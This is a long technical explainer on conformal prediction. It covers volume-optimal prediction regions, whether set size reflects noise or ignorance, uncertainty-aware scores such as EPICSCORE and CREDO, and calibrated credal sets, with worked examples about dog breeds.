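To see why, suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a trillion equal cells. Outcomes might be spread evenly over the whole interval, or they might fall only in a billion cells picked at random, with a total length of 0.001. In either case, a thousand observations would almost certainly fall in a thousand different cells, so the data look the same.

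A region with 90% coverage in the first world must have an average length of at least 0.9. The method can't distinguish the two worlds, so its regions are about as long in the second, where a length of 0.0009 would have been enough.

The formal result uses OPT(P, c), the smallest volume of any region with probability at least c under the distribution P. For any ε between 0 and α, some distribution exists for which

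expected volume ≥ OPT(P, 1 − α + ε).

Since ε can be as close to α as we like, a method with a 90% target may do no better than the smallest region with 99.99% coverage. The proof, like that of the impossibility result for conditional coverage, uses hypothesis testing theory. On the interval from 0 to 1, the length of a region is the probability that it contains a uniformly random point. A short region with high coverage would therefore be a test that separates real outcomes from uniform ones, and no such test works against every alternative.

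### A guarantee for unions of intervals

Gao and colleagues restore a guarantee by comparing the region only with unions of k intervals. Let OPTₖ(P, c) be the smallest total length of k intervals that together have probability at least c under P. In the second world above, three intervals can't separate a billion scattered cells from the gaps between them, so even the best three have a total length of almost 0.9, which a method can match.

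The restriction works because unions of k intervals have a VC dimension of 2k. With enough data, the share of the n observations in every such union is therefore within order √(k/n) of the union's true probability. This lets the method search the data for the shortest union without overfitting badly. The result holds for any distribution, as long as the draws are independent. If the distribution's density has at most k peaks, the shortest union of k intervals is also the shortest region overall.

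Suppose ten dogs weigh 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 36, 37, 38, 39 and 48 kg. The shortest single interval that contains nine of them runs from 20 to 39 kg, a length of 19 kg. Two intervals, 20–24 kg and 36–39 kg, contain the same nine dogs and have a total length of 7 kg.

Checking every combination of intervals takes too long on large datasets, so the algorithm uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller problems. Sort the outcomes as y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, and let L(i, j, c) be the shortest total length of i intervals that contain at least c observations and end at yⱼ. If the last interval starts at yₛ and the one before it ends at yₑ, then

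L(i, j, c) = min over s and e of [yⱼ − yₛ + L(i − 1, e, c − (j − s + 1))].

The algorithm computes this for one interval, then two, and so on up to k. To save time, it rounds the counts to multiples of γn, where γ is a small fraction. The running time is then at most proportional to n³k/γ, and the total length of the resulting union is at most that of the shortest union containing an additional fraction γ of the observations.

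The shortest union of intervals on the training data may miss too many new outcomes, so it needs calibration. The method builds a nested sequence of sets around it. To make a larger set, it extends the nearest interval to the closest observation outside. To make a smaller one, it removes the end point that saves the most length. Split conformal prediction then counts how many of these sets contain each held-out outcome, where a higher count means a better fit, and uses the counts to choose one set.

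The result has coverage of at least 1 − α for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its length is also at most

OPTₖ(P, 1 − α + 1/n + 4δ + γ),

where n is the number of observations in each half of the data and δ must be large compared with √((k + log n)/n). This requires a lot of data. The theorem also assumes that 3δ + γ + 1/n is at most α. Even if δ were only equal to √((k + log n)/n), three intervals at an 80% target would need more than 2,400 observations in each half.

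When there are inputs, the method first estimates the distribution of the outcome for each input. It then runs the same algorithm, using evenly spaced quantiles of that estimate as the observations. Marginal coverage holds even if the estimate is poor, but near-minimal volume and approximate conditional coverage require it to be accurate for most inputs.

Other guarantees use different restrictions. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) keeps a given score and optimises a threshold that varies with the input, chosen from a limited class of functions to avoid overfitting. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* obtains approximate volume optimality for several outcomes by restricting the allowed regions. Coverage needs only exchangeable data, but *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that all known guarantees of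 minimal volume for standard conformal prediction need stronger assumptions.

### How much the restriction costs in practice

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 600 draws from an equal mixture of three normal distributions, centred at −6, 0 and 8 with standard deviations of 0.01, 1 and 0.5. At an 80% coverage target, the smallest possible region has a length of 3.02. Their method produced a region of length 3.14 using three intervals, while an interval centred on the mean was about 14.5 long.

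The comparison also included a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each observation and adds the bumps together. With a bump width close to the best for these data, its level set was 4.48 long. No single width suits peaks as different as these, and the result changed greatly with the width. The new method gave similar lengths for any k from 3 to 10, so users don't need to know the exact number of peaks.

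In another simulation, about 16% of outcomes were exactly 0 and another 16% were exactly 2. For a 30% coverage target, the best region is those two points, which have zero length. The method with two intervals found them. A density estimate usually misses this solution because it spreads the probability at each point over nearby values.

Two further simulations included inputs and used a 70% target. In one, outcomes clustered around whole numbers. The other had 20 inputs, and the outcome distribution often had two peaks.

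| Method | Clusters | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.42 | 4.10 |
| Shortest interval from an estimated distribution | 1.29 | 4.05 |
| Level sets of an estimated density | 1.75 | 3.60 |
| Dynamic programming, one interval | 1.14 | 4.00 |
| Dynamic programming, several intervals | 0.45 | 3.55 |

Coverage ranged from 69% to 74%. Using several intervals helped greatly with the clusters, where a smooth density estimate fits badly. With two broader peaks, the improvement over density level sets was only about 1%. All the tests used simulated data, and most of the data had several distinct peaks, which favours the method. At ordinary sample sizes, the tests support the method better than the theorem does, because 600 observations are too few to meet the theorem's conditions.

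### Comparing volumes

Volume depends on the units of the outcome. Measuring weight in grams instead of kilograms makes every interval 1,000 times longer. This doesn't matter when comparing methods on one task, because all the lengths change by the same factor. But a 5 kg interval for a dog's weight can't be directly compared with a €20,000 interval for a house's price. Dividing by the typical size of the outcome, as Romano and colleagues did, removes the units, but some tasks are still harder than others.

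Changing the scale in other ways can reverse a comparison within one task. With scaled residuals, the puppy's interval of 2.5–3.5 kg was a tenth as long as the adult's interval of 35–45 kg. On a logarithmic scale, the puppy's interval is longer, at 0.34 compared with 0.25, because it is wider relative to the weight. Using interval width as a sign of uncertainty therefore requires choosing a scale first.

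A region's volume also depends on the number of outcomes, k. Making a region 10% wider in every direction increases its volume by 10% with one outcome but by 159% with ten. Taking the kth root of the volume, as Braun and colleagues did, makes both increases 10%. The adjusted volume still averages over outcomes that may have different units, so it is more useful for ranking methods on one dataset than for ranking datasets by difficulty.

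## Whether set size measures noise or ignorance

A large prediction set may mean that the model is uncertain about that input, as many users assume. But users can't tell from the set's size whether more data would help. It would help with the thermal image but not with the blurred photo.

When a classifier uses split conformal prediction with the probability score, the prediction set depends only on the estimated label distribution and a threshold that is the same for every input. The blurred photo and the thermal image have the same forecast, so they get the same set at every threshold. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) gives a similar reason for expecting set size to capture mainly aleatoric uncertainty, but notes that nobody has formalised the link. Set size is a coarse measure, since four breeds allow only five sizes.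 *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) proposes a finer one based on credal sets.

### Noise and model error in one residual

Regression shows how the two kinds of uncertainty become mixed. Suppose a dog's weight is Y = f(X) + ε, where f(x) is the average weight of dogs that look like x, and ε is the noise, meaning the individual dog's deviation from that average. If the model predicts f̂(x), its error is δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x), and the absolute residual is

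|Y − f̂(X)| = |ε + δ(X)|.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2025) treats the noise ε as the aleatoric part of a residual and the model's error δ as the epistemic part. A residual of 4 kg could come from an unusually heavy dog and a perfect model, or from an average dog and a model that is 4 kg off. The average squared residual doesn't separate the two parts either. At x it equals σ(x)² + δ(x)², where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise, so noise of 3 kg with an error of 4 kg gives the same value as noise of 5 kg with no error.

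Split conformal prediction pools the residuals from all inputs and uses them to set one threshold. The threshold reflects the noise and model error of the whole population, but we can't tell from it which is larger for a particular input. Sale and colleagues examine the consequences in three cases.

Suppose first that the noise has the same distribution everywhere and the model is off by the same amount everywhere. All inputs have the same distribution of residuals, so a 90% interval has 90% coverage at each of them, and its length correctly reflects the total uncertainty. But the length doesn't show how much of that uncertainty comes from noise and how much from model error. The interval is 3.29 kg long both when there is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 kg and no model error, and when there is no noise and a constant error of 1.645 kg.

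When the noise varies but the model error is constant, a plain interval can't adapt, but scaling the residuals by an estimate of σ(x) makes the length follow the noise. Sale and colleagues say the scaled residuals then have the same shape of distribution at every input, but this is exactly true only if the constant error is zero. Suppose the noise is 0.4 kg for puppies and 4 kg for adults, half of the dogs are puppies, and the model is off by 0.4 kg for all of them. Because the error is as large as the noise for puppies but only a tenth of it for adults, scaled intervals with 90% coverage overall cover about 84% of puppies and 96% of adults.

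In general, noise and model error both vary. An interval scaled only by the noise will be too short where the model is badly wrong and the noise is low. Training σ(x) on the size of held-out errors can help where there are enough examples, because those errors include δ(x), but where examples are scarce, σ(x) is itself poorly estimated. Sale and colleagues point to scores that use a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty.

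### Set size and disagreement among annotators

If set size measures label noise, images that people label differently should get larger prediction sets. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested this on four datasets where several people had labelled each image. They trained eight standard image networks on each dataset and built the sets with the probability, APS and RAPS scores. The target coverage was 90% for ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled part of ImageNet, and 95% for CIFAR-10H (small photographs of animals and vehicles), MLRSNet (satellite images) and FER+ (facial expressions).

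They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each set's size and the number of different labels people gave the image. This correlation is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They also compared set size with the entropy of the network's forecast, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations among the eight networks. Results for RAPS were similar to those for APS.

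| Dataset | People per image | Images with several labels | Human labels, probability score | Human labels, APS | Entropy, probability score | Entropy, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | about 50 | 56% | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| MLRSNet | 50 | 97% | −0.01 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| FER+ | about 9 | 70% | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
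| ImageNet-ReaL | 5 | 16% | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.95 |

Most of the correlations with human labels were weak, and the highest of the 96 was 0.41. The correlations with entropy were usually much stronger. Set size therefore followed the network's forecast fairly closely, but the forecast poorly predicted whether people would disagree. The networks were well calibrated on average, with a median calibration error of 0.024. Calibration error is an average over many images, so a low value doesn't mean the forecast for any one image matched the distribution of human labels.

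Some features of the test probably lowered the correlations. On CIFAR-10H, sets from the probability score had 1.04 labels on average. If 4% of sets have two labels and the rest have one, the correlation can't exceed about a third, even if the two-label sets belong to exactly the most disputed images. The number of different labels that annotators chose is also a crude measure of disagreement, because one careless annotator out of fifty can add a label. Hagos and Lundström allowed for this by repeating the comparison with the entropy of the human labels on CIFAR-10H and FER+, the two datasets that record how many people chose each label. Most of those correlations were weak too.

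Annotators may correctly label one satellite image both "airport" and "airplane", but the networks learned from a single label per image. If that label is always "airport" for such images, it isn't noisy, and the best prediction set is {airport}. This could explain part of the near-zero correlation on MLRSNet, where almost every image had several labels.

The study is good evidence against treating the size of a single set as a measure of how much people disagree. It is weaker evidence against conformal calibration, since much of the mismatch was already in the networks' forecasts. Coverage also often failed to rise with set size on MLRSNet and ImageNet-ReaL, the datasets with the most classes.

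### Average set size and information

Set size has a firmer theoretical basis as an average. Zhang and Bates study how the average size falls when the classifier gets an additional feature, such as a DNA test result. They relate this reduction to Shannon information, which is the average fall in the entropy of the label distribution from learning the feature.

Their argument starts from the earlier loss of set size plus 1/λ for a miss. With the best set, a label with probability p adds either 1 or p/λ to the expected loss, whichever is smaller, so the smallest expected loss is

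L(λ) = Σ min(1, p(y)/λ).

Now take the area under this curve as λ goes from 0 to 1. A label with probability p contributes 1 at every λ up to p, which gives an area of p. Above that it contributes p/λ, which gives an area of −p ln p. Since the probabilities sum to one,

∫₀¹ L(λ) dλ = 1 + H, where H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

is the entropy. Let I(λ) be the average amount by which the feature lowers L(λ). Subtracting the area with the feature from the area without it cancels the 1s and leaves

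Shannon information = ∫₀¹ I(λ) dλ.

The blurred photo provides a check. Without the DNA test, both breeds have a probability of one half, so L(λ) is 2 for λ up to 0.5 and 1/λ above that. With the test, one breed is certain and L(λ) is always 1. The reduction I(λ) is therefore 1 up to 0.5 and 1/λ − 1 above it. The areas under these two pieces are 0.5 and 0.193. They add up to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the entropy of a fair coin toss, as expected.

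A conformal predictor uses only one threshold, so the reduction in average set size depends on I(λ) near that threshold and not on the whole integral. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the calibrated probability thresholds without and with the feature, m₁ and m₂ the corresponding miss rates, and D₁ and D₂ the extra losses caused by errors in the model's probabilities. Zhang and Bates prove that

I(λ₂) − D₂ + (m₂ − m₁)/λ₂ ≤ reduction in average size ≤ I(λ₁) + D₁ + (m₂ − m₁)/λ₁.

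When every photograph is like the blurred one and the probabilities are correct, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and both sets always contain the true label. The lower bound is then 0 and the upper bound is 1, while the actual reduction, from two labels to one, is 1. The bounds can therefore be loose even with a perfect model, and with many classes and few calibration examples they can be too wide to be useful.

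Two features with the same Shannon information can also have different effects on set size. In one simulation, one such feature reduced set size more at coverage targets above 60%, and the other reduced it more at lower targets. Apart from calibration and model error, a degraded feature, such as a noisier version of the DNA test, can't reduce the average set size more than the original does.

Zhang and Bates checked the theory on 11 datasets. In simulations with known probabilities, violations of the bounds approached zero as the sample size grew. On real data they had to treat the model's own probabilities as correct, so they call those results corroboration rather than a strict test.

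Another experiment compared rules for choosing features one at a time. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, choosing the feature that most reduced set size gave sets averaging 12.7 labels across the steps, compared with 13.8 when choosing by Shannon information and 14.2 when choosing at random. On a dataset of printed letters, the averages were 2.75, 2.80 and 4.46, respectively. The first rule's advantage is unsurprising because it selects directly for small sets, but the gap shows that set size and Shannon information can lead to different choices of features in practice.

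This is consistent with the weak correlations on individual images, because the theorem is about an average and many patterns of individual sizes have the same average. For example, removing one label from the sets for half of the photographs lowers the average by 0.5, as does removing two labels from the sets for a quarter of them. The bounds also account for errors in the probabilities through D₁ and D₂, so a network can give misleading sizes for many images without violating the theorem.

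Even when the predicted probabilities are correct, set size is not a reliable measure of uncertainty about a single input, since very different forecasts can give sets of the same size and a flat forecast can give an empty set. The theorem also concerns noise more than ignorance, because adding a feature reduces the aleatoric uncertainty that remained given the old features, while a shortage of training data appears only in the allowance for model error.

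### Refitting on a candidate label

Full conformal prediction retrains the model with each candidate label for the new input, which can reveal ignorance that a single forecast doesn't show. Suppose the engineer adds the thermal image to the training data as a husky and refits the classifier. No similar image has a different label, so the probability of "husky" for that image may rise sharply. Adding the image as a malamute instead would lower that probability just as sharply. Adding the blurred photo with either label would change little, because the training data already contain many photos like it.

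Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, call this change in probability the model's formability, written Φ. They show that it is directly related to epistemic uncertainty when the learner is Bayesian. Such a learner keeps many models θ, each with a weight π(θ) for how plausible it is given the data. If model θ gives label c a probability of p_θ, the learner's forecast for c is the weighted average

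w = Σ π(θ) p_θ.

After the engineer adds the input with label c, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to that label, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are π(θ)p_θ/w, so the new forecast is Σ π(θ)p_θ²/w. Formability is the new forecast minus the old one:

Φ = Σ π(θ)p_θ² / w − w.

Multiplying both sides by w gives

wΦ = Σ π(θ)p_θ² − w²,

and the right-hand side is the variance of p_θ across the models. The variance measures how much the plausible models disagree about the label, which is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty.

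Suppose two equally weighted models give "husky" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the thermal image, so the forecast w is 0.5. Refitting with the image labeled as a husky changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and the new forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Formability Φ is therefore 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and wΦ is 0.16. This equals the variance, since both models are 0.4 away from the average and 0.4² = 0.16. For the blurred photo, both models give a probability of 0.5, so the forecast is the same as for the thermal image, but the weights stay equal after the refit, and Φ and the variance are zero.

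The same effect explains why full conformal prediction doesn't always produce smaller sets than the split version. The full version also trains on the calibration data, which improves the model and tends to shrink the sets. But it trains on each candidate label too, which raises that label's probability and can bring wrong labels into the set where data are scarce. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 and on CoraML, a network of scientific papers. With little data and many features, the split version produced smaller sets. The gap closed with more training or calibration data or fewer features, and in some settings the full version then produced smaller sets than the split version.

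A simulation with three overlapping classes shows the mechanism. The classifier was first trained on three points per class, then refitted with 42 calibration points. For a new point inside a dense cluster, adding a wrong label raised that label's probability by at most 0.13. For a point far from all the data, adding any of the three labels raised that label's probability by about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full conformal set contained all three.

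They then moved the new point and compared the sum of wΦ over the labels with the entropy of the forecast. The table gives averages over five draws of the data, with the entropy scaled so that its maximum is 1.

| Position of the new point | True label | Entropy | Sum of wΦ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the three classes | nearly equal chances | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Centre of one class | almost certain | 0.32 | 0.02 |
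| Far beyond that class | almost certain | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Entropy was close to its maximum both between the classes, where the label was random, and far from the data, where the label was almost certain but the classifier had no nearby examples to learn it from. The sum of wΦ was more than twice as high far from the data as it was between the classes. In another simulation, the researchers moved the classes closer to the point midway between them, so that more labelled points surrounded it. Its label stayed random and the average entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.92, but the sum of wΦ fell from 0.28 to 0.06.

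An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights and no distribution over models, so wΦ is only an estimate of the variance. In tests on images and graphs, wΦ was often about as good as the best existing methods at identifying inputs the model would get wrong. The difference in size between full and split sets did poorly, because it reduces a continuous change in probability to whether a label is in or out of the set.

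These tests don't show that wΦ isolates ignorance, since either kind of uncertainty can cause a model to get an input wrong. On images from outside the training distribution, where ignorance should matter most, an older measure also based on refitting did better than wΦ. That measure is log(1 + ΣΦ), which leaves out the weighting by w.

Refitting also takes a lot of computation, as it does in full conformal prediction. To reduce it, the researchers refit only a small part of each image network and used a single training step for language models answering four-option questions. They consider a clear version of the measure for language models an open problem. If all the plausible models give the same wrong answer, the variance is zero, however high the epistemic uncertainty.

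### Scores that widen sets where data are scarce

Another approach builds an estimate of ignorance into the nonconformity score. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) presents two ways to do this with an ensemble, a group of models trained on slightly different versions of the data. The scaled version, UACQR-S, moves both ends of each interval by q · g(x) instead of a constant q, where g(x) measures how much the ensemble's quantile estimates vary at x. If the estimates differ by 0.2 kg for a common breed and 1 kg for a rare one, the adjustment is five times larger for the rare breed.

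The other version, UACQR-P, sets each end of the interval at a percentile of the ensemble's estimates and uses calibration to choose the percentile. Both versions have the usual marginal guarantee. They need no more computation than the ordinary method when training already produces many models, as it does for a random forest.

EPICSCORE can modify any nonconformity score. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, divide the calibration data into two parts. They use the first part to fit a Bayesian model that predicts the distribution of the original score s at each input. Averaging over the plausible versions of this model gives a cumulative distribution F(s | x), and the new score is

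s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x).

The second part of the data then sets the threshold t in the usual way. If s is the absolute residual, the interval is the prediction plus or minus the predicted t-quantile of s at x. Suppose t is 0.9 and the predicted 90% quantile is 4 kg for a common breed, which makes the interval 8 kg wide. For a rare breed, the plausible models disagree about how large the errors are, and averaging them might raise the quantile to 7 kg and the width to 14 kg.

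The marginal guarantee holds no matter how poor the Bayesian model is. Coverage also approaches the target at every input as the calibration data grow, if the predicted distribution of scores converges to the true one.

For classification, EPICSCORE resembles APS with probabilities averaged over the plausible models. This can enlarge the set when a single network would have been overconfident, but it doesn't distinguish between the two dog images. The models' "husky" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the thermal image average to 0.5, the same as for the blurred photo, so both images get the same set. In a demonstration with an ImageNet network and CIFAR-100 photographs, EPICSCORE produced larger sets than APS for unusual images and small sets for ordinary ones.

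Cabezas and colleagues also tested EPICSCORE on 13 regression datasets with a coverage target of 90%. They used the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the length of the interval, so lower is better. In the comparison based on quantile regression, the neural-network version was best or statistically tied for best on 12 of them. Its score was 24% lower than that of conformalised quantile regression on wave-energy converter data, 2% lower on protein data and 1% higher on schools data. These improvements may not all come from estimating ignorance, because EPICSCORE also adapts to noise that varies between inputs.

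CREDO keeps the estimate of ignorance separate from the estimate of noise. Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, draw many plausible models from a Bayesian learner, each of which predicts its own lower and upper quantile. They discard the most extreme lower ends and upper ends, then take the lowest and highest that remain. This envelope comes from a credal set, since it covers the intervals of a whole group of plausible distributions. Split conformal prediction then moves both ends by the same amount, τ, to reach the target coverage. The length of the final interval has three parts:

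length = average length of the models' own intervals + extra length of the envelope + 2τ.

Suppose the plausible models' intervals for an adult dog average 10 kg in length, the envelope runs from 32 to 48 kg, and τ is 0.5 kg. CREDO's interval is then 17 kg long, with 10 kg attributed to noise, 6 kg to ignorance and 1 kg to calibration. When the nearest training examples are far away, an adaptive version discards fewer extreme models, which widens the envelope.

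The researchers divided the average interval length for outliers (unusual test inputs) by the average for ordinary inputs. A ratio above 1 means that outliers got longer intervals on average. The table shows five of the 12 datasets.

| Dataset | Conformalised quantiles | UACQR-S | EPICSCORE | Adaptive CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Aerofoil noise | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
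| House prices | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Superconductors | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Electricity grid | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Conformalised quantile regression gave unusual inputs shorter intervals than ordinary ones on six of the 12 datasets. The outcomes for those inputs may be less noisy, so the shorter intervals aren't necessarily a mistake, but they show that interval length isn't a reliable warning of unfamiliar inputs. On nine datasets, the ratio of interval length for unusual inputs to that for ordinary ones was higher with adaptive CREDO than with conformalised quantile regression. This is partly by design, because the adaptive version widens intervals for isolated inputs, but the version without this adjustment had similar ratios, such as 1.09 for concrete and 1.64 for houses.

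The longer intervals for outliers did not usually make the predictions worse overall. On a version of the interval score, adaptive CREDO was best or tied for best on nine datasets. It did clearly worse than EPICSCORE on two others, scoring 13% higher for aerofoils and 15% higher for a power plant. These tests used a different set-up from the earlier ones, and in them EPICSCORE's advantage over conformalised quantile regression on the wave-energy data was only 3%.

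Cabezas and colleagues also checked how CREDO divides the interval length. The share attributed to ignorance tended to be higher for outliers than for the most typical inputs, and the difference was especially clear on six datasets. This is expected, but the true amounts of noise and ignorance in real data are unknown, so the test can't show whether the division is accurate. If every plausible model is wrong in the same way, the envelope stays narrow, and the calibration step then compensates by adding the same amount to every interval.

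## Predicting a set of probability distributions

A credal set can represent noise and ignorance separately because its position and size can vary independently. With two breeds, the set is an interval of probabilities for "husky". A short interval near 50% means the label is noisy, and a short one near 0% or 100% means it is almost certain. A long interval represents ignorance about which of these is true.

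The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Peter Walley proposed in 1996, makes this exact. If k of the n labels for one kind of photograph are "husky", the credal set contains every probability from

k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s),

where s is a constant, usually 1 or 2. The lower end treats s imaginary extra labels as malamutes, and the upper end treats them as huskies. The length of the interval is s/(n + s), which depends on the number of labels but not on how they split. With s = 2, 50 huskies among 100 labels give an interval from 49% to 51%, and 5 among 10 give one from 42% to 58%. With no labels, the interval runs from 0% to 100%. The first and last of these are the credal sets for the blurred photo and the thermal image in the opening example.

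The formula needs many labels for inputs of the same kind, but few photographs are exactly alike, so a classifier needs another way to decide how large each credal set should be.

### Ensembles and random sets

The convex hull of an ensemble's forecasts, which is the set of all their weighted averages, can serve as a credal set. With two breeds, the hull is the interval from the lowest forecast to the highest. If the members' husky probabilities range from 0.48 to 0.52 for the blurred photo and from 0.1 to 0.9 for the thermal image, the two credal sets differ greatly, even if both averages are 0.5.

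The hull may not contain the true label distribution, since all members can share the same error. Adding a member cannot shrink the hull, so one badly trained network may determine most of the hull's extent.

*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network that can assign probability to a set of labels without dividing it among them. The paper illustrates this with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. One roll in three shows a covered face, and an observer then knows only that the result is 1 or 2. From these observations alone, the probability of a 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/3.

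Suppose the network assigns 0.5 to the husky, 0.1 to the samoyed and 0.4 to the pair {husky, malamute}. These numbers are called masses. The 0.4 can be divided between the two breeds in the pair in any proportion, so the credal set allows 50% to 90% for the husky, 0% to 40% for the malamute and exactly 10% for the samoyed. Splitting the 0.4 equally gives the centre of the set, which is 70% for the husky, 20% for the malamute and 10% for the samoyed.

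The network learns from ordinary single labels. For each set of labels it predicts a belief, which is the total mass on that set and its subsets. When the true breed is a husky, the target is 1 for every set that contains the husky and 0 for the rest. For images like the blurred photo, the targets for {husky} and {malamute} are each 1 half the time, while the target for the pair is always 1. A network that matches these averages assigns the pair itself a mass of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its credal set shrinks to the correct distribution, as it should when the label is noisy. For the thermal image, no target constrains the beliefs, so the size of the credal set depends on how the network extrapolates.

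Even ten classes form 1,023 non-empty sets, so the network uses only the single classes and a limited number of larger sets. To choose the larger sets, the method fits an ellipsoid to the training images of each class in a three-dimensional feature space and keeps the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most.

In experiments, the network detected images from unfamiliar sources better than Bayesian and ensemble methods did. Some of that success came from the entropy of the credal set's centre, which is a single distribution. The set's width did especially well on a difficult ImageNet test.

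### Calibrating a credal set

Conformal calibration can guarantee that credal sets contain the right distribution at a chosen rate, but it needs examples where that distribution is known. One label per photograph is not enough. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, therefore use items that many people have labelled. The share of people who chose each label is the item's annotator distribution. The method has four steps:

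1. Train a classifier to predict the annotator distribution.
2. For each of n calibration items, measure the distance between the predicted and annotated distributions.
3. Choose the threshold from these distances, as in split conformal prediction.
4. For a new input, return every distribution whose distance from the forecast is within the threshold.

One possible distance is total variation, which for two breeds is the difference in the probability of "husky". If the threshold is 0.15 and the classifier predicts 55% husky, the credal set runs from 40% to 70% husky.

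The usual rank argument applies, with distributions in place of labels. If λ(X) is the annotator distribution for a new input, Q(X) is the credal set and the items are exchangeable, then

P(λ(X) ∈ Q(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

This is marginal coverage again, so the credal sets could still miss most of the time for some kinds of input.

The researchers tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs are unusually ambiguous because they come from cases where an earlier panel of five had disagreed. The researchers randomly split the 3,113 pairs ten times, each time using 500 for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training. Average coverage was at or above the target for all five scores tested.

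The table shows how much of the space of possible distributions the credal sets contained for three example pairs, at a target of 80%.

| Second sentence of the pair | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Wasserstein | Inner product | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women drinking water | 24% | 18% | 28% | 36% | 6% |
| People screaming | 33% | 20% | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| Photograph of a snowboarder | 31% | 27% | 26% | 34% | 8% |

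The first four scores compare the annotated distribution with a single forecast. For the last score, the network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible label distribution. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the density at the annotated distribution to the highest density. The Dirichlet sets varied much more in size than the others.

The classifier can be trained without annotator distributions, as long as they are available for calibration. On CIFAR-10H, Javanmardi et al. used a network trained on single labels, with 9,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing. They summarised each credal set by the lowest and highest entropy among its members, counting the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference as epistemic. For one image, the network assigned a much higher probability to "cat" than to "dog", while the annotators were almost evenly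 split. The range of entropies was wide, a correct sign that the forecast might understate the noise in the labels. But this image was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a wide range is a correct warning.

### One threshold for every input

Methods that measure the distance from a single forecast give both dog images the same credal set, which runs from 35% to 65% husky at a threshold of 0.15. If every specialist would call the dog in the thermal image a husky, the true distribution is 100% husky, which lies outside the credal set.

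The threshold does reflect how much the classifier has learned about the population as a whole. A classifier that has learned little makes larger errors on the calibration items, which raises the threshold for every input. In a simulation with three classes, the credal sets shrank as the researchers increased the training data from 10 examples to 1,000.

A Dirichlet network can vary the size of the credal set from input to input. Suppose there are two breeds and the calibrated threshold keeps every distribution whose density is at least a tenth of the highest. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters (50, 50) then gives a credal set from about 39% to 61% husky. With parameters (1, 1), all distributions are equally dense, so the credal set runs from 0% to 100%. These sets would suit the two dog images if the network predicted (50, 50) for the blurred photo and (1, 1) for the thermal image,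 but conformal calibration can't ensure that it does.

Javanmardi and his co-authors also tried dividing each distance by the entropy of the forecast plus a small constant. On ChaosNLI, distances varied more when the forecast had high entropy, so this adjustment gave confident forecasts smaller credal sets. It lowered the average epistemic uncertainty, but it can't distinguish the two dog images, because their forecasts are identical and so have the same entropy. The adjustment would have to use something that differs between the images, such as disagreement in an ensemble.

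### Annotators are only a sample

The guarantee covers the annotator distribution, which is an estimate. If half of all qualified people would say "husky", the share who say so has a standard error of 5 percentage points in a panel of 100 and 22 points in a panel of five.

Javanmardi and colleagues prove a guarantee for the true distribution under an extra assumption. At every input, replacing the true distribution with the annotated one must change the score by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then calibrates at the stricter error level

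(α − δ)/(1 − δ)

and adds ε to the threshold. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stricter level is about 0.053. With 100 annotators and total variation, ε is about 0.1 for a photograph like the blurred one, which lengthens the credal set by up to 20 percentage points. With five annotators, all five agree on such a photograph 6% of the time, so ε has to exceed 0.5. Adding that much to the threshold would give the blurred photo a credal set containing every distribution.

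The adjustment may often be unnecessary. Noise in the annotations usually increases the distances in the calibration data, so the credal sets are already larger than they need to be. In almost all simulated settings, they contained the true distribution at about the target rate or above it, even with one label per item. But the sets could be very large when items had few labels. In one three-class example at a 95% target, the total-variation set contained every possible distribution when each item had one label and 6% of them when each had 100.

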